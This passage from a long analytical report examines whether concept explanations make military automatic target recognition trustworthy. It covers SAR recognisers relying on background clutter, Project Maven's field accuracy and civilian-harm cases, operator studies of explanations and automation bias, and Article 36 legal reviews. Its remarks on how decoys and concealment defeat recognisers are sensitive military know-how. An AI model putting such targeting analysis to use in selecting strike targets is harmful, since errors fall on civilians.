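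These figures show that the background contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. They don't show that a network trained on whole images uses it, since the vehicle alone would also be enough. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, addressed this by dividing up the scores of eight networks trained on whole MSTAR images. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a result among those who produced it:

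contribution of a region = average of (score with the region − score without it), over every order in which software can reveal the regions

Suppose the score is 0 with nothing visible, 3 with only the clutter, 4 with only the vehicle and 10 with both. The clutter adds 3 if the software reveals it first and 6 if the vehicle is already visible, so its contribution is the average, 4.5. The same calculation gives 5.5 for the vehicle.

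Li and colleagues divided each image into vehicle, shadow and clutter, and measured how much each contributed to the classifications of eight networks. Clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50%, and it was larger than the vehicle's in four of the networks. The network with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, relied the most on clutter (50%) and the least on the vehicle (27%). In another network, the vehicle counted against the correct label for four of the ten vehicle types.

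They traced part of the problem to the ratio between the vehicle's brightness and the clutter's, which differed between vehicle types in the same way in the training and test images. When they evened out these ratios, the networks relied less on the clutter, but the larger networks still used its texture. Nobody outside the programme can fully explain the pattern, because the details of how it collected the images aren't public.

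Li and colleagues replaced hidden regions with artificial noise, and as with other deletion tests, a network may behave oddly on images unlike any it has seen. Shaya's study avoids most of this problem by changing the scene instead. Shaya trained networks on vehicles in two simple scenes and tested them on real images from three cluttered ones. Accuracy on whole images fell from 96.8% in the training scenes to 22.8% in the new ones. Networks that were only ever given the vehicle reached 30.8% and did better in all three new scenes, which shows that the background had been causing some of the other networks' errors.

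In *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, Dong, Han and colleagues (2023) also found that networks trained on the vehicle alone did better than networks trained on whole images. They propose a change to training that reduces the background's influence. In Shaya's experiments, training on more radar images did not reduce it. SARATR-X, which was first trained on about 180,000 radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle covered, about six points more than the network first trained on ordinary photographs. The two scored the same on whole images, so an army that compared only their benchmark scores would not see this difference.

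Removing the background would not settle whether a network relies on the parts people would name. In a 2018 study that Shaya reviews, Heiligers and Huizing reached 77.0% accuracy on MSTAR using only the shadows. A vehicle's shadow may be a good reason for a label, but a soldier wouldn't list it as a part. A network given only the vehicle can also rely on the vehicle's length or overall brightness. The 30.8% accuracy in new scenes suggests that what these networks learned about the vehicles was also fragile.

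### Named parts in radar images

Recent work on explaining radar recognisers mostly describes echoes. Engineers have long summarised a radar image as a set of scattering centres, which are the points that return most of the energy, along with their positions and the kind of shape that would produce them. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) converts a network's internal features into components of this kind and computes the label from them:

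prediction = r₁ × λ₁ + r₂ × λ₂ + …

Here each r is a component and each λ is its weight, so the sum works like the launcher's score. The method gave accurate results on four benchmark datasets. Its components have a clear physical meaning for a radar engineer, who can tell a flat plate from an inside corner. An officer would still have to know which part of a launcher forms that corner. *SAR-GTR* (2025) also feeds scattering information into a network to try to improve recognition.

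*Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) comes closer to measuring reliance on parts. The network divides the target into five or six regions, which are numbered rather than named, and calculates how much each contributes to the label. The paper supports these regions with a set of pictures and describes their extraction as rough. On a dataset of aircraft, region 4 contributed most to every type, so it probably helps the network recognise that a target is an aircraft but does little to distinguish one type from another.

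*Physics-Driven Semantic Scattering Structure Understanding of Aircraft Target in SAR Images* (2026) comes closest to the officer's screen. It defines ten points on an aircraft, including the nose tip, wing roots, engine inlets and top of the tail, and links each to the way it reflects radar. An engine inlet, for example, acts as a cavity, and a wing tip scatters the pulse from its edge. The description also records whether each point is visible and how the points fit together. Part names can therefore be combined with radar physics, at least for aircraft, whose layout hardly varies. But finding an engine inlet with this software doesn't show that a separate classifier used the inlet to choose its label.

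Adding names with language models takes less work, but the names still may not describe what the recognition model relies on. If every T-72 in a training set has a caption with the word "tracked", a model can learn to output that word whenever it recognises a T-72, even if it does so from the grass around the tank.

Few published studies on radar, and seemingly even fewer on infrared, check whether the parts people would name match what a military recognition model computes. For overhead photographs, one of the few examples is the work of Canizales and colleagues, who explained satellite images of ships using concepts that included "sausage".

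### Project Maven

The best-known ATR programme in military use is Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Earlier attempts to automate image analysis had been sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, according to *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report by the think tank SCSP. Maven's recognition software now feeds the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for combining intelligence from many sources. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how possible targets in live drone or satellite video appear inside yellow boxes and people review the labels.

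Two reports on the early accuracy of Project Maven's software seem to conflict, but both could be true. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, the software identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, reports that more than half of the software's early detections were wrong. If a video contains 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them but also marks 100 rocks and sheds as vehicles, it has found 80% of the vehicles, while about 56% of its detections are wrong.

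The software had trouble whenever it was used in a new location. General Jack Shanahan, who directed the project, told reporters that a new location might have more scrub, fewer buildings or unfamiliar animals, and that his team needed the first five days to adjust the algorithm (IBTimes UK). Manson described much worse failures to The Wire China. Algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines. In Ukraine, they couldn't recognise objects in snow, and detection scores dropped to between 10% and 30%. The scores began to recover after the military collected new images and the vendors retrained the algorithms.

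Manson mentions that the background in the Philippines was largely green and that the objects were different. Either could have caused the collapse, so the figure there doesn't prove that the software relied on the desert. A test like Shaya's, with vehicles from the desert against a green background, would separate the two possible causes.

Another failure in Ukraine is better evidence about whether the models rely on parts. Manson says the algorithms couldn't detect when a tank had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. The turret is one of the first things a soldier learns to look for. Software that detected turrets and used them would have had some way to register that one was missing. The algorithms may have responded to turrets but had no label for a wrecked tank, in which case an explanation listing "turret" or its absence would have solved a real problem.

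According to Bloomberg figures relayed by York (2024) in *NYT: Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. There is no matching figure for soldiers in snow, so the gap in bad weather could be larger or smaller than it looks. Manson adds that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human performance. Software that is less accurate than a person can still be worth using because it can search far more imagery. The Modern War Institute at West Point (2026) similarly says that algorithms exceed people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy.

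Those figures are old for this field, and Maven has grown a lot since. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports, citing officials, that its users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The officials also credited the system with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war against Iran, or about 340 a day. Recognition has presumably improved, but neither the user count nor the strike count measures it. Manson reports that the software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that its accuracy at sea is still lower than anyone would want. On a boat with one camera, a drop of spray can interrupt the tracking.

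Even a correct label can lead to a bad strike. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the vehicle was carrying three farm labourers, two of whom died. The US military rejected the survivor's claim. The software had correctly detected a vehicle, and an explanation that outlined its wheels would have been accurate. Shabibi's wider analysis, which covers early strikes in Somalia, found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm. Which strikes used its algorithms remains classified, so Shabibi could not determine how often a wrong label was to blame.

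### Hidden, copied and missing vehicles

Armies hide their vehicles, and a recogniser that relies on parts will perform worse when they do. If the crew covers the tubes, a model that depends on "launch tubes" should give a lower score, while one that depends on the clearing will give the same score as before. An army that ranks its models by how many hidden launchers they find could therefore choose the one that relies on worse evidence, even though the people at the well would be better off if the model missed the launcher.

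Decoys create the opposite problem. Their makers copy the features that an enemy looks for, so a good copy of a vehicle's tubes and tracks can easily fool a model that relies on them. On radar, a decoy may need only a few metal corners in the right places. The parts also don't show whether a vehicle still works. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software picked out a decommissioned tank, soldiers confirmed it, and the system passed the target to a rocket launcher. Nothing in the tank's outline showed that it was decommissioned.

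When trees hide half of the vehicle, the explanation needs to distinguish between a part that is absent and a part that the camera can't see. "No drill mast" would be a reason to attack only if the camera can see where a mast would be. The visibility entries in the aircraft description could record this difference, which a simple list of detected concepts leaves out.

Low resolution is a harder limit. MSTAR's images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so two tubes whose centres are 30 centimetres apart may merge into one bright streak. ATRNet-STAR's resolution of 12 to 15 centimetres is better but still coarse for telling a tube from a bundle of pipes. If software reports "launch tubes" in an image that can't show individual tubes, it must have inferred them from something else.

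Vehicles missing from the training data may pose the greatest danger to civilians. Shaya simulated an army with a nearly complete image library by training a network on all 40 types at one angle but only 30 of them at the test angle. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, the network correctly identified the other ten types 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when it had no images of any type at the test angle. It labeled 89.5% of the images of those ten as one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle, compared with the 75% expected from random guessing among all 40. Apparently the network had learned to classify anything seen from that angle as one of those 30.

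An army is likely to have many images of launchers from the angles its drones use, and few of drilling rigs. On this evidence, its model would tend to label a rig as something it was trained on, without any sign of uncertainty. Concepts could help if the model has learned "drill mast" from other vehicles, because a mast would look out of place on a launcher. A simpler remedy, which doesn't involve explanations, is Shaya's proposal that the system compare the angle of each new image with the angles in its library and pass the image to an analyst if the gap is too large for any of the candidates.

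### Swapping the parts and the ground

The pairs of images described earlier test an explanation. A similar exercise can test the recogniser itself, even if it gives no explanations. The army would need a launcher, a drilling rig and a few sites that supplied none of the training images. Testers would put tubes and pipes on each chassis in turn, park it on soil and on grass, and record the model's score for every combination. They could then calculate:

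effect of the tubes = average score with tubes − average score without tubes

effect of the ground = average score on soil − average score on grass

If recognition depends on the named parts, the first number will be large and the second close to zero. The launcher model from the village would give 1.60 for the tubes and 1.35 for the ground, so the ground matters 84% as much as the tubes.

The testers would have to repeat this from several angles, in snow and with part of the vehicle hidden, using the drone's own sensor. They should also show the same images to trained soldiers to get the baseline that Maven lacked. For radar, they could add a third load, such as a stack of steel guard rails about as long as the tubes. If the rails raise the score as much as the tubes do, the model is responding to any long, bright object, and "launch tubes" is the wrong name for what it detects.

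## Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

Even a model that relies on launch tubes will sometimes be wrong, and in a decision-support system the officer has to catch its mistakes. How hard this is depends partly on how rare launchers are.

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are launchers. The model labels 95% of the launchers correctly, but it also labels 5% of the other vehicles as launchers. On average, this gives:

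right alerts = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

wrong alerts = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

The officer gets about 59 alerts, and only 16% of them are correct. The model classifies 95% of all vehicles correctly, but there are so many ordinary vehicles that most of the alerts come from them.

An explanation helps only if it lets the officer reject the other 50 without also rejecting the real launchers. If the officer accepts a share a of the right alerts and a share b of the wrong ones, then:

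share of accepted alerts that are right = 9.5a / (9.5a + 49.5b)

If the officer accepts the same share of right and wrong alerts, 16% of the accepted alerts are right, however large or small that share is. An explanation that raises both shares by the same amount therefore adds about five strikes on the wrong vehicles for every extra one on a launcher. If the officer accepts 90% of the right alerts, they can accept only about 2% of the wrong ones if nine in ten accepted alerts are to be right. Average accuracy can hide a rise in accepted wrong alerts, so the most useful experiments measure separately how people respond to right and wrong outputs.

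### Early experiments

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four kinds of visual explanation on 950 people recruited online, mostly using photographs of birds. Two were heat maps. The other two matched parts of the photograph with similar patches from training images, which is closer to what the officer's screen shows, although the patches had no names.

In one task, participants saw the explanation for the model's answer, but not the name it had given the object, and judged whether the answer was right. With heat maps from Grad-CAM, they believed 72% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones. With ProtoPNet, one of the patch methods, they believed 73% of the right answers and 54% of the wrong ones. In another task, they saw explanations for four possible answers, again without names, and had to choose the right one. With Grad-CAM, they succeeded 71% of the time when the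 model was right, but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between how well a heat map fitted the object and how confident people were in the model's answer. A more accurate outline around the cylinders might therefore do little to change the officer's mind.

The study had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show that explanations made people more gullible. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also objects that the study hid the numbers attached to each matching patch, so participants couldn't follow how the model reached its label.

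Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, included the missing comparison. They noticed that in earlier studies the AI had been more accurate than the people, who could improve simply by agreeing with it, so they chose examples on which the two were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test.

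People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation of the answer judged 88% correctly. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, perhaps because most people could spot its mistakes without help.

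These explanations were of text, not images, but the results suggest that a probability of 0.88 next to the label might help the officer as much as the two concepts do, provided testers have checked such probabilities against real vehicles.

DARPA also ran a four-year programme on explainable AI. *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes its plan to measure users' understanding, trust and performance. Programme slides on the National Academies website give a total of 12,700 participants. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved participants' performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help.

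One team in the programme, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), got a clearly positive result in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*. They asked people who knew the computer game StarCraft II to defend a base with two groups of marines. Players could hand one group over to an AI that did well in some situations and badly in others. The players studied explanations of the AI's moves in replays, because the AI was too complex to explain during play. Afterwards, they understood better when the AI would do well, and their results improved. The researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. This supports using explanations to teach officers before a mission, when they don't have to decide in four seconds.

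### Concept explanations in 2026

The experiment closest to the officer's screen is by Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*. In two studies with 705 people in total, participants classified ten emails as legitimate or fraudulent, or ten photographs as one of two species of sparrow. A bottleneck model helped some of them, using six concepts such as "time pressure" for the emails and "striped chest" for the birds. It was right about eight of the ten items. These were the participants' average accuracies:

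| Task | No help | Label only | Label and concepts | Concepts they could change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The differences between the label-only groups and the concept groups were not statistically significant. On the emails that the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. The officer needs this kind of improvement, but the study of sparrows did not find a significant one.

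About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who changed them averaged 86%, significantly better than the label-only group. They may have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues doubt that this fully explains their higher average, because excluding the inactive people made no difference in the email study.

The active users correctly labelled 65% of the sparrows that the model had mislabelled. The reported averages imply that people with no help were right on roughly 69% of similar images, so even the best use of the concepts probably did no more than undo the harm of seeing a wrong label. The benefit came from the images that the model had labelled correctly.

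Applying these results to the 59 alerts gives a rough idea of their practical value. For the emails, the acceptance rate for correct labels is calculated from the reported averages.

| Results from | Right alerts accepted | Wrong alerts accepted | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds with Grad-CAM | 7 | 33 | 17% |
| Birds with ProtoPNet | 7 | 27 | 21% |
| Emails, label only | 8 | 22 | 27% |
| Emails, label and concepts | 8 | 16 | 34% |
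| Sparrows, active users of the controls | 9 | 17 | 33% |

Six fewer wrong alerts would matter greatly to the people near those six vehicles, but two-thirds of the accepted alerts would still be wrong. An officer who knew that five in six alerts were false would probably be more suspicious than these participants, who mostly saw correct labels. However, Bogani and colleagues chose photographs that clearly showed all six bird features, whereas a launcher's crew would try to hide the launcher's features.

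Factory inspectors have done much better. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) cites a study in which heat maps raised the share of defects they found from 82% to 93% without slowing them down. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defects found and the share of good products passed, rose from 88.6% to 96.3%, which implies that the share of good products they wrongly rejected fell from about 4.8% to 0.4%. If officers did as well with the 1,000 vehicles, about 70% of the vehicles they identified as launchers would be launchers, up from about 15%.

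The inspectors' task was probably better suited to explanations. Inspectors know what a product should look like, so once a heat map shows them where to look, they can often see for themselves whether there is a fault. Officers may be able to do the same if a drill mast is in plain view, but not if they have never seen this kind of rig.

### Noticing that the model relies on the ground

An officer or tester also has to recognise a bad reason when they see one. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 people pictures of trespassers near railway tracks, with a simulated AI's judgement of whether each trespasser was in danger. Five other pictures served as the explanation, and any feature that stayed the same in all five was supposed to be one the AI relied on.

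Participants rated the AI from 0 to 100, giving it 60.1 on average when the pictures kept the person's distance from the tracks the same and 48.5 when the distance varied. For the background, which was irrelevant to the danger, the corresponding ratings were 55.0 and 53.6, which was not a significant difference. Only 5 of the 59 participants rated the AI at least five points lower for relying on the background, while 14 rated it at least five points higher. An instruction video had warned participants that overly similar pictures might mean the AI would fail elsewhere.

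An earlier study, *When concept-based XAI is imprecise* (2025), tested whether people can tell a useful generalisation from a mistake. According to Müller and Klausing's summary, participants preferred precise matches and rated generalisations as low as systematic mistakes.

These participants had to infer the background's role by comparing pictures. The words "bare soil, +1.35" would be much harder to miss, and participants in Achtibat and colleagues' experiment usually recognised a model's reliance on a black border. So the screen should label the soil in words, and testers who work from example images should check specifically for repeated backgrounds.

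A wrong explanation can be worse than none. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment in which deliberately incorrect explanations made people, especially non-experts, less accurate at classifying birds. In another, on architectural styles, people who had worked with incorrect explanations also did worse afterwards on their own. An officer who trains with unfaithful explanations might therefore become worse at recognising launchers even with the software switched off.

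### Automation bias in civilians and cadets

Most evidence about military tasks concerns advice without explanations. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Participants made a choice, received advice described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers randomised whether the advice was right.

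People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for people with the least background and 16% for those with the most, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. A short course on AI might therefore make some officers more trusting before further training makes them less so.

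Switching wasn't always a mistake, since the advice was sometimes right. A later study, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), isolated the mistakes. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education on the same task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to check the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail.

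In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. Among rounds in which the AI was wrong, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. This is good evidence that automation bias varies between groups and is not inevitable in people with military training.

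The study is weaker evidence that the academy's training caused the difference. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is close to chance, and people who can't do a task have more reason to take advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but volunteers at a military academy may also differ from other students in ways no questionnaire measures.

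The groups failed to switch after correct advice at nearly the same rate, 44% and 45%. Kahn and colleagues count these failures as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good, but acknowledge that they may only reflect confidence in the first answer. An officer needs to avoid both errors, because a launcher wrongly dismissed may fire on a town.

They also cite a review that found people made more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. A better launcher model would produce fewer wrong alerts, but the officer might get worse at catching the remaining ones.

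### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Although people operated the batteries, their control was largely nominal if their organisation expected them to defer to those settings.

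An on-screen explanation might not have saved the aircraft. The message "no friendly signal" could have faithfully explained the software's classification, but it would have given the crew another reason to fire. The crew needed information from outside the faulty system, such as where friendly aircraft were flying, and enough time to use it.

Kahn and colleagues treat the USS Vincennes as an example of the opposite error. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Wood, by contrast, counts overconfidence in the system among the causes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, a display that made operators more sceptical of every output would have made the disaster more likely.

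### The reports about Lavender

In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that the Israeli military had used a system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. One intelligence officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. The military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine every target independently.

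Kahn and colleagues consider the reports that analysts spent only seconds on each target "likely incorrect", citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*. They think the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. If so, the problem lies with the commander rather than the analyst. The wrong alerts in the launcher example also depend on a threshold that somebody chose. If a commander lowers it to find more launchers, the officer will usually get more false alerts about drilling rigs as well.

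According to the magazine, Lavender scored people using data about them, such as their communications, and did not recognise objects in images. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko et al., 2025) lists Lavender under command and control, separately from weapons platforms. The case is therefore relevant to hurried approval, but not to explanations that outline launch tubes. A system like Lavender could display the reasons for a score, for example that a person often changes phones. But an analyst couldn't check that by zooming in on an image, and it would be a poor reason to kill someone even if it were true.

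### How much a person can take in

At 30 seconds each, the 59 alerts would take about half an hour. At four seconds each, they would take about four minutes, and an officer checking six concepts per alert would have less than a second per concept. In the experiment on reviews, where no lives were at stake, participants spent about 17 seconds on each review.

It's hard to say how much harm time pressure does by itself. In the nine-country experiment, people switched their answers about 3 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time available and how much of the aircraft was hidden. None of the experiments on concept explanations described here compared decisions made in four seconds with decisions made in 30, and an army would need that comparison before setting a pace for its officers.

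The number of concepts is easier to control. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded from user studies that explanations become much less useful beyond 32 concepts, and Bogani and colleagues chose six to keep the mental effort low. One model in *HIVE* had a decision tree with 511 branching points. Trial participants found it overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked people to judge only the last two steps.

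A short list leaves out some concepts, as the officer's screen left out the bare soil. One compromise would be to show the concepts that contributed most, whether or not they are parts of the vehicle, and combine the rest in a single line. In the village example, the screen would show three concepts, with nothing left to combine.

### What the interface can do

The officer could judge the vehicle before seeing the model's label. An officer who has already written down "drilling rig" has to notice the disagreement when the screen shows "launcher". In both aircraft experiments, participants made their own judgment before seeing the advice, but neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much the order helps.

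If the software shows the officer only vehicles it has labelled as launchers, the officer knows the label without reading it. To prevent this, the software would have to mix in vehicles it had not flagged. Adding one for every alert would double the officer's work to 118 vehicles, but it would give the army a running measure of how many launchers the model misses.

In the sparrow study, letting people change the concepts had a measured benefit. Participants were right 88% of the time when they had changed a concept and 79% when they hadn't. They changed 33% of the wrong concepts and only 5% of the correct ones, but this left two-thirds of the mistakes in place. In the email task, where it was less clear whether a concept was present, changing one brought no gain. A targeting concept such as "launch tubes" is more like "striped chest" from the sparrow task than "time pressure" from the email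 task, as long as the camera can see the tubes.

Bansal and colleagues showed people evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. Doubting the AI would have helped only if they could then find the right answer. An officer who sees evidence for both "launcher" and "rig" may need a second camera angle more than another explanation.

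The screen could also state how thoroughly the model has been tested in similar conditions. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the source of the advice was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the description made little difference to the public. The description was unrelated to whether the advice was right in the experiment, but it could be related in the field, where "tested on six drilling rigs" would give the officer a good reason to be careful.

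### When there is no operator

None of this applies directly to the patrolling drone, because nobody accepts or rejects its alerts. Both a and b are therefore 100%. If the drone met all 1,000 vehicles and had enough ammunition, it would attack about 59 of them, 50 wrongly. For nine in ten of its strikes to hit launchers, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. As calculated earlier, it would take about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show a rate that low.

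Judging first, editing concepts and seeing a confidence score all require a person to be involved after the drone labels a vehicle and before it strikes. A longer patrol order can't replace that person, because the officer who writes it hasn't seen any of the vehicles. Van Diggelen and colleagues expect people to get better at predicting a system's responses as they become familiar with it. That could help the officer choose a safer road, but the officer still wouldn't know which vehicles on that road the drone will mislabel.

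The experiments are still indirectly relevant, because people decide whether the drone is ready for use. If testers overlook a repeated background, as most participants in the railway experiment did, nobody may discover that the drone relies on soil before it starts firing.

### An experiment with imagery analysts

To find out whether concept explanations help officers, an army could test serving imagery analysts and the officers who approve strikes. They would watch drone video of vehicles whose identity the researchers knew for certain. Launchers would be as rare as in the field, and some of the model's errors would come from the ground and others from drill pipes. The researchers would assign each participant at random to one of four displays:

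1. the video with the vehicle marked but no label
2. the label and a tested probability
3. the label, the probability and the concepts with their outlines
4. the same as the third, but with concepts and outlines taken from other images

The fourth display, which shows scrambled explanations, would test whether any benefit came from the content of the explanation. If scrambled explanations worked as well as real ones, the real ones might have helped only by making people slow down, and a compulsory pause would be a simpler way to do that.

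Each group would work at four seconds, 30 seconds and without a limit. In the groups with labels, half the participants would judge before seeing the label and half afterwards, which would finally measure the effect of judging first. For those who judged first, the researchers could use two measures that *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) applied to the operators of a drone security system. They amount to:

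good use of the model = switches to the right label / cases where the person was wrong and the model right

good self-reliance = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the model wrong

The main result for all participants would be the shares of correct and incorrect labels they accepted. They should also have to report how many people were near the vehicle and whether any building was in range, to test whether reading the concepts takes attention away from civilians.

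The experiment would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accepted wrong labels from 50% to 40%, at the usual 5% significance level. Several judgements by one analyst aren't independent, so the real number would be higher. At the base rate in the example, 385 wrong alerts would come with only about 74 right ones, so measuring how many real launchers people reject would take even longer.

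The army should decide in advance what would count as success. A reasonable standard would be that, at the pace the army intends to use, people with real explanations accept far fewer wrong labels than people who see only the probability, wrongly reject hardly any more launchers, and notice civilians just as often. If the explanations helped only when there was no time limit, they would belong in training and testing, but an officer with four seconds to decide would be better off without them.

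## Whether legal reviewers and investigators can use the explanations

A lawyer who reviews the launcher model before the army buys it may have weeks to study it, and an investigator may have months after a strike. Both can use methods that are too slow for an officer with four seconds, such as searching for minimal sets of concepts. But they have to reach formal findings, so an explanation matters to them only if it could change a finding or the conditions attached to it.

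### How states review weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Hardly any targeting software would be unlawful in all circumstances, so the useful part of a review is usually the list of circumstances in which it would be. The state has to consider how it expects to use the weapon, but not every possible misuse.

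The article doesn't specify who carries out the review or what evidence they need, and states don't have to publish the result. The ICRC tried to fill these gaps with a guide in 2006. It advises states to begin reviewing a weapon while it is still an idea and to review it again at each major decision in its development. Lawyers should work with engineers, military officers, doctors and environmental specialists, and should see test results on accuracy and reliability as well as the maker's description. A state that buys a weapon abroad should do its own review instead of relying on the seller's. The guide also recommends keeping records of all reviews.

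More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but in 2006 the ICRC knew of only a handful of states with procedures for reviewing weapons. Sweden and the United States both started reviews in 1974, three years before the protocol existed. In Sweden, a standing delegation with legal, military, medical and technical members reviews weapons. In Britain, military lawyers do this, advising at several points during procurement. In the United States, lawyers in each military department review that department's weapons. The Pentagon's 2023 directive also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons twice, first after a preliminary legal review and before formal development, and again after a full legal review and before fielding.

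Membership of the protocol is a poor indicator of how well a state reviews weapons. Ukraine's delegate told the GGE that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations transcript of 2 September. Türkiye, which is not a party, asked the GGE to remove the wording taken from Article 36 from its text.

States have begun to compare how they review weapons that use AI. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a meeting that the Australian government convened in Geneva in March 2025, after two earlier ones in Sydney. Government experts described how their countries review weapons, including AI-enabled capabilities. Such exchanges are voluntary, and the GGE on LAWS encouraged them in its December text only within the limits of national security and commercial secrecy. Britain's delegate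 considered the encouragement of exchanges the most valuable part of the text's paragraph on legal reviews, because exchanges can build confidence in other states' standards.

Reviewers also have to decide what to do with principles that aren't law. Liivoja (2025), in *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, compared seven sets of them. What the Pentagon calls "traceable" appears as "understanding" in the British set and has no counterpart in Singapore's. Liivoja concludes that obeying the law is necessary but not sufficient for responsible use, and that the other principles may help people interpret the law. On this reading, a reviewer couldn't prohibit the launcher model just because nobody can explain its labels, but could ask whether an officer who doesn't understand the labels can take the precautions the law requires.

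### A review of the launcher model

Suppose the army submits the launcher model for review as part of the patrolling drone. Concept evidence would help with some of the reviewer's questions and be irrelevant to others:

| Question | What concept evidence adds | What else the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this a weapon, means or method of warfare? | Nothing | The system's role in an attack |
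| Does a treaty ban it, or would it cause unnecessary suffering? | Nothing | Facts about the warhead |
| Can users direct it at military objectives? | Signs of what it confuses with launchers | Error rates on civilian vehicles |
| Can they anticipate and limit its effects? | Conditions in which errors are likely | Tests in those conditions, and limits on area, time and strikes |
| Can they judge proportionality? | Almost nothing | Blast data, and rules about civilians nearby |
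| Can they verify targets and stop an attack? | Something to check, if a person approves each strike | Trials with operators, and a working way to abort |
| Do commanders know its limits? | A fault that instructors can describe | Training and written instructions |

Article 36 clearly covers an armed drone that uses a targeting model. If the same model only proposed targets to an officer, lawyers would disagree about whether Article 36 covered it. A cautious state would review it anyway, because a wrong label can lead to the same strike.

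Suppose the engineers report that bare soil supplies 39% of the positive contributions to the launcher score. The reviewer needs to know how this affects vehicles that aren't launchers. According to the minimal sets, the model labels a tracked excavator on bare soil a launcher, with a score of 0.35. On grass, the excavator scores −1.00, while a real launcher still scores 0.60.

The reviewer could therefore approve the drone only for use over grassland, where the model would still find launchers and would no longer mislabel excavators. Without the concept evidence, the reviewer might have seen a few unexplained errors on construction vehicles and imposed the wrong restriction, such as a minimum distance from building sites.

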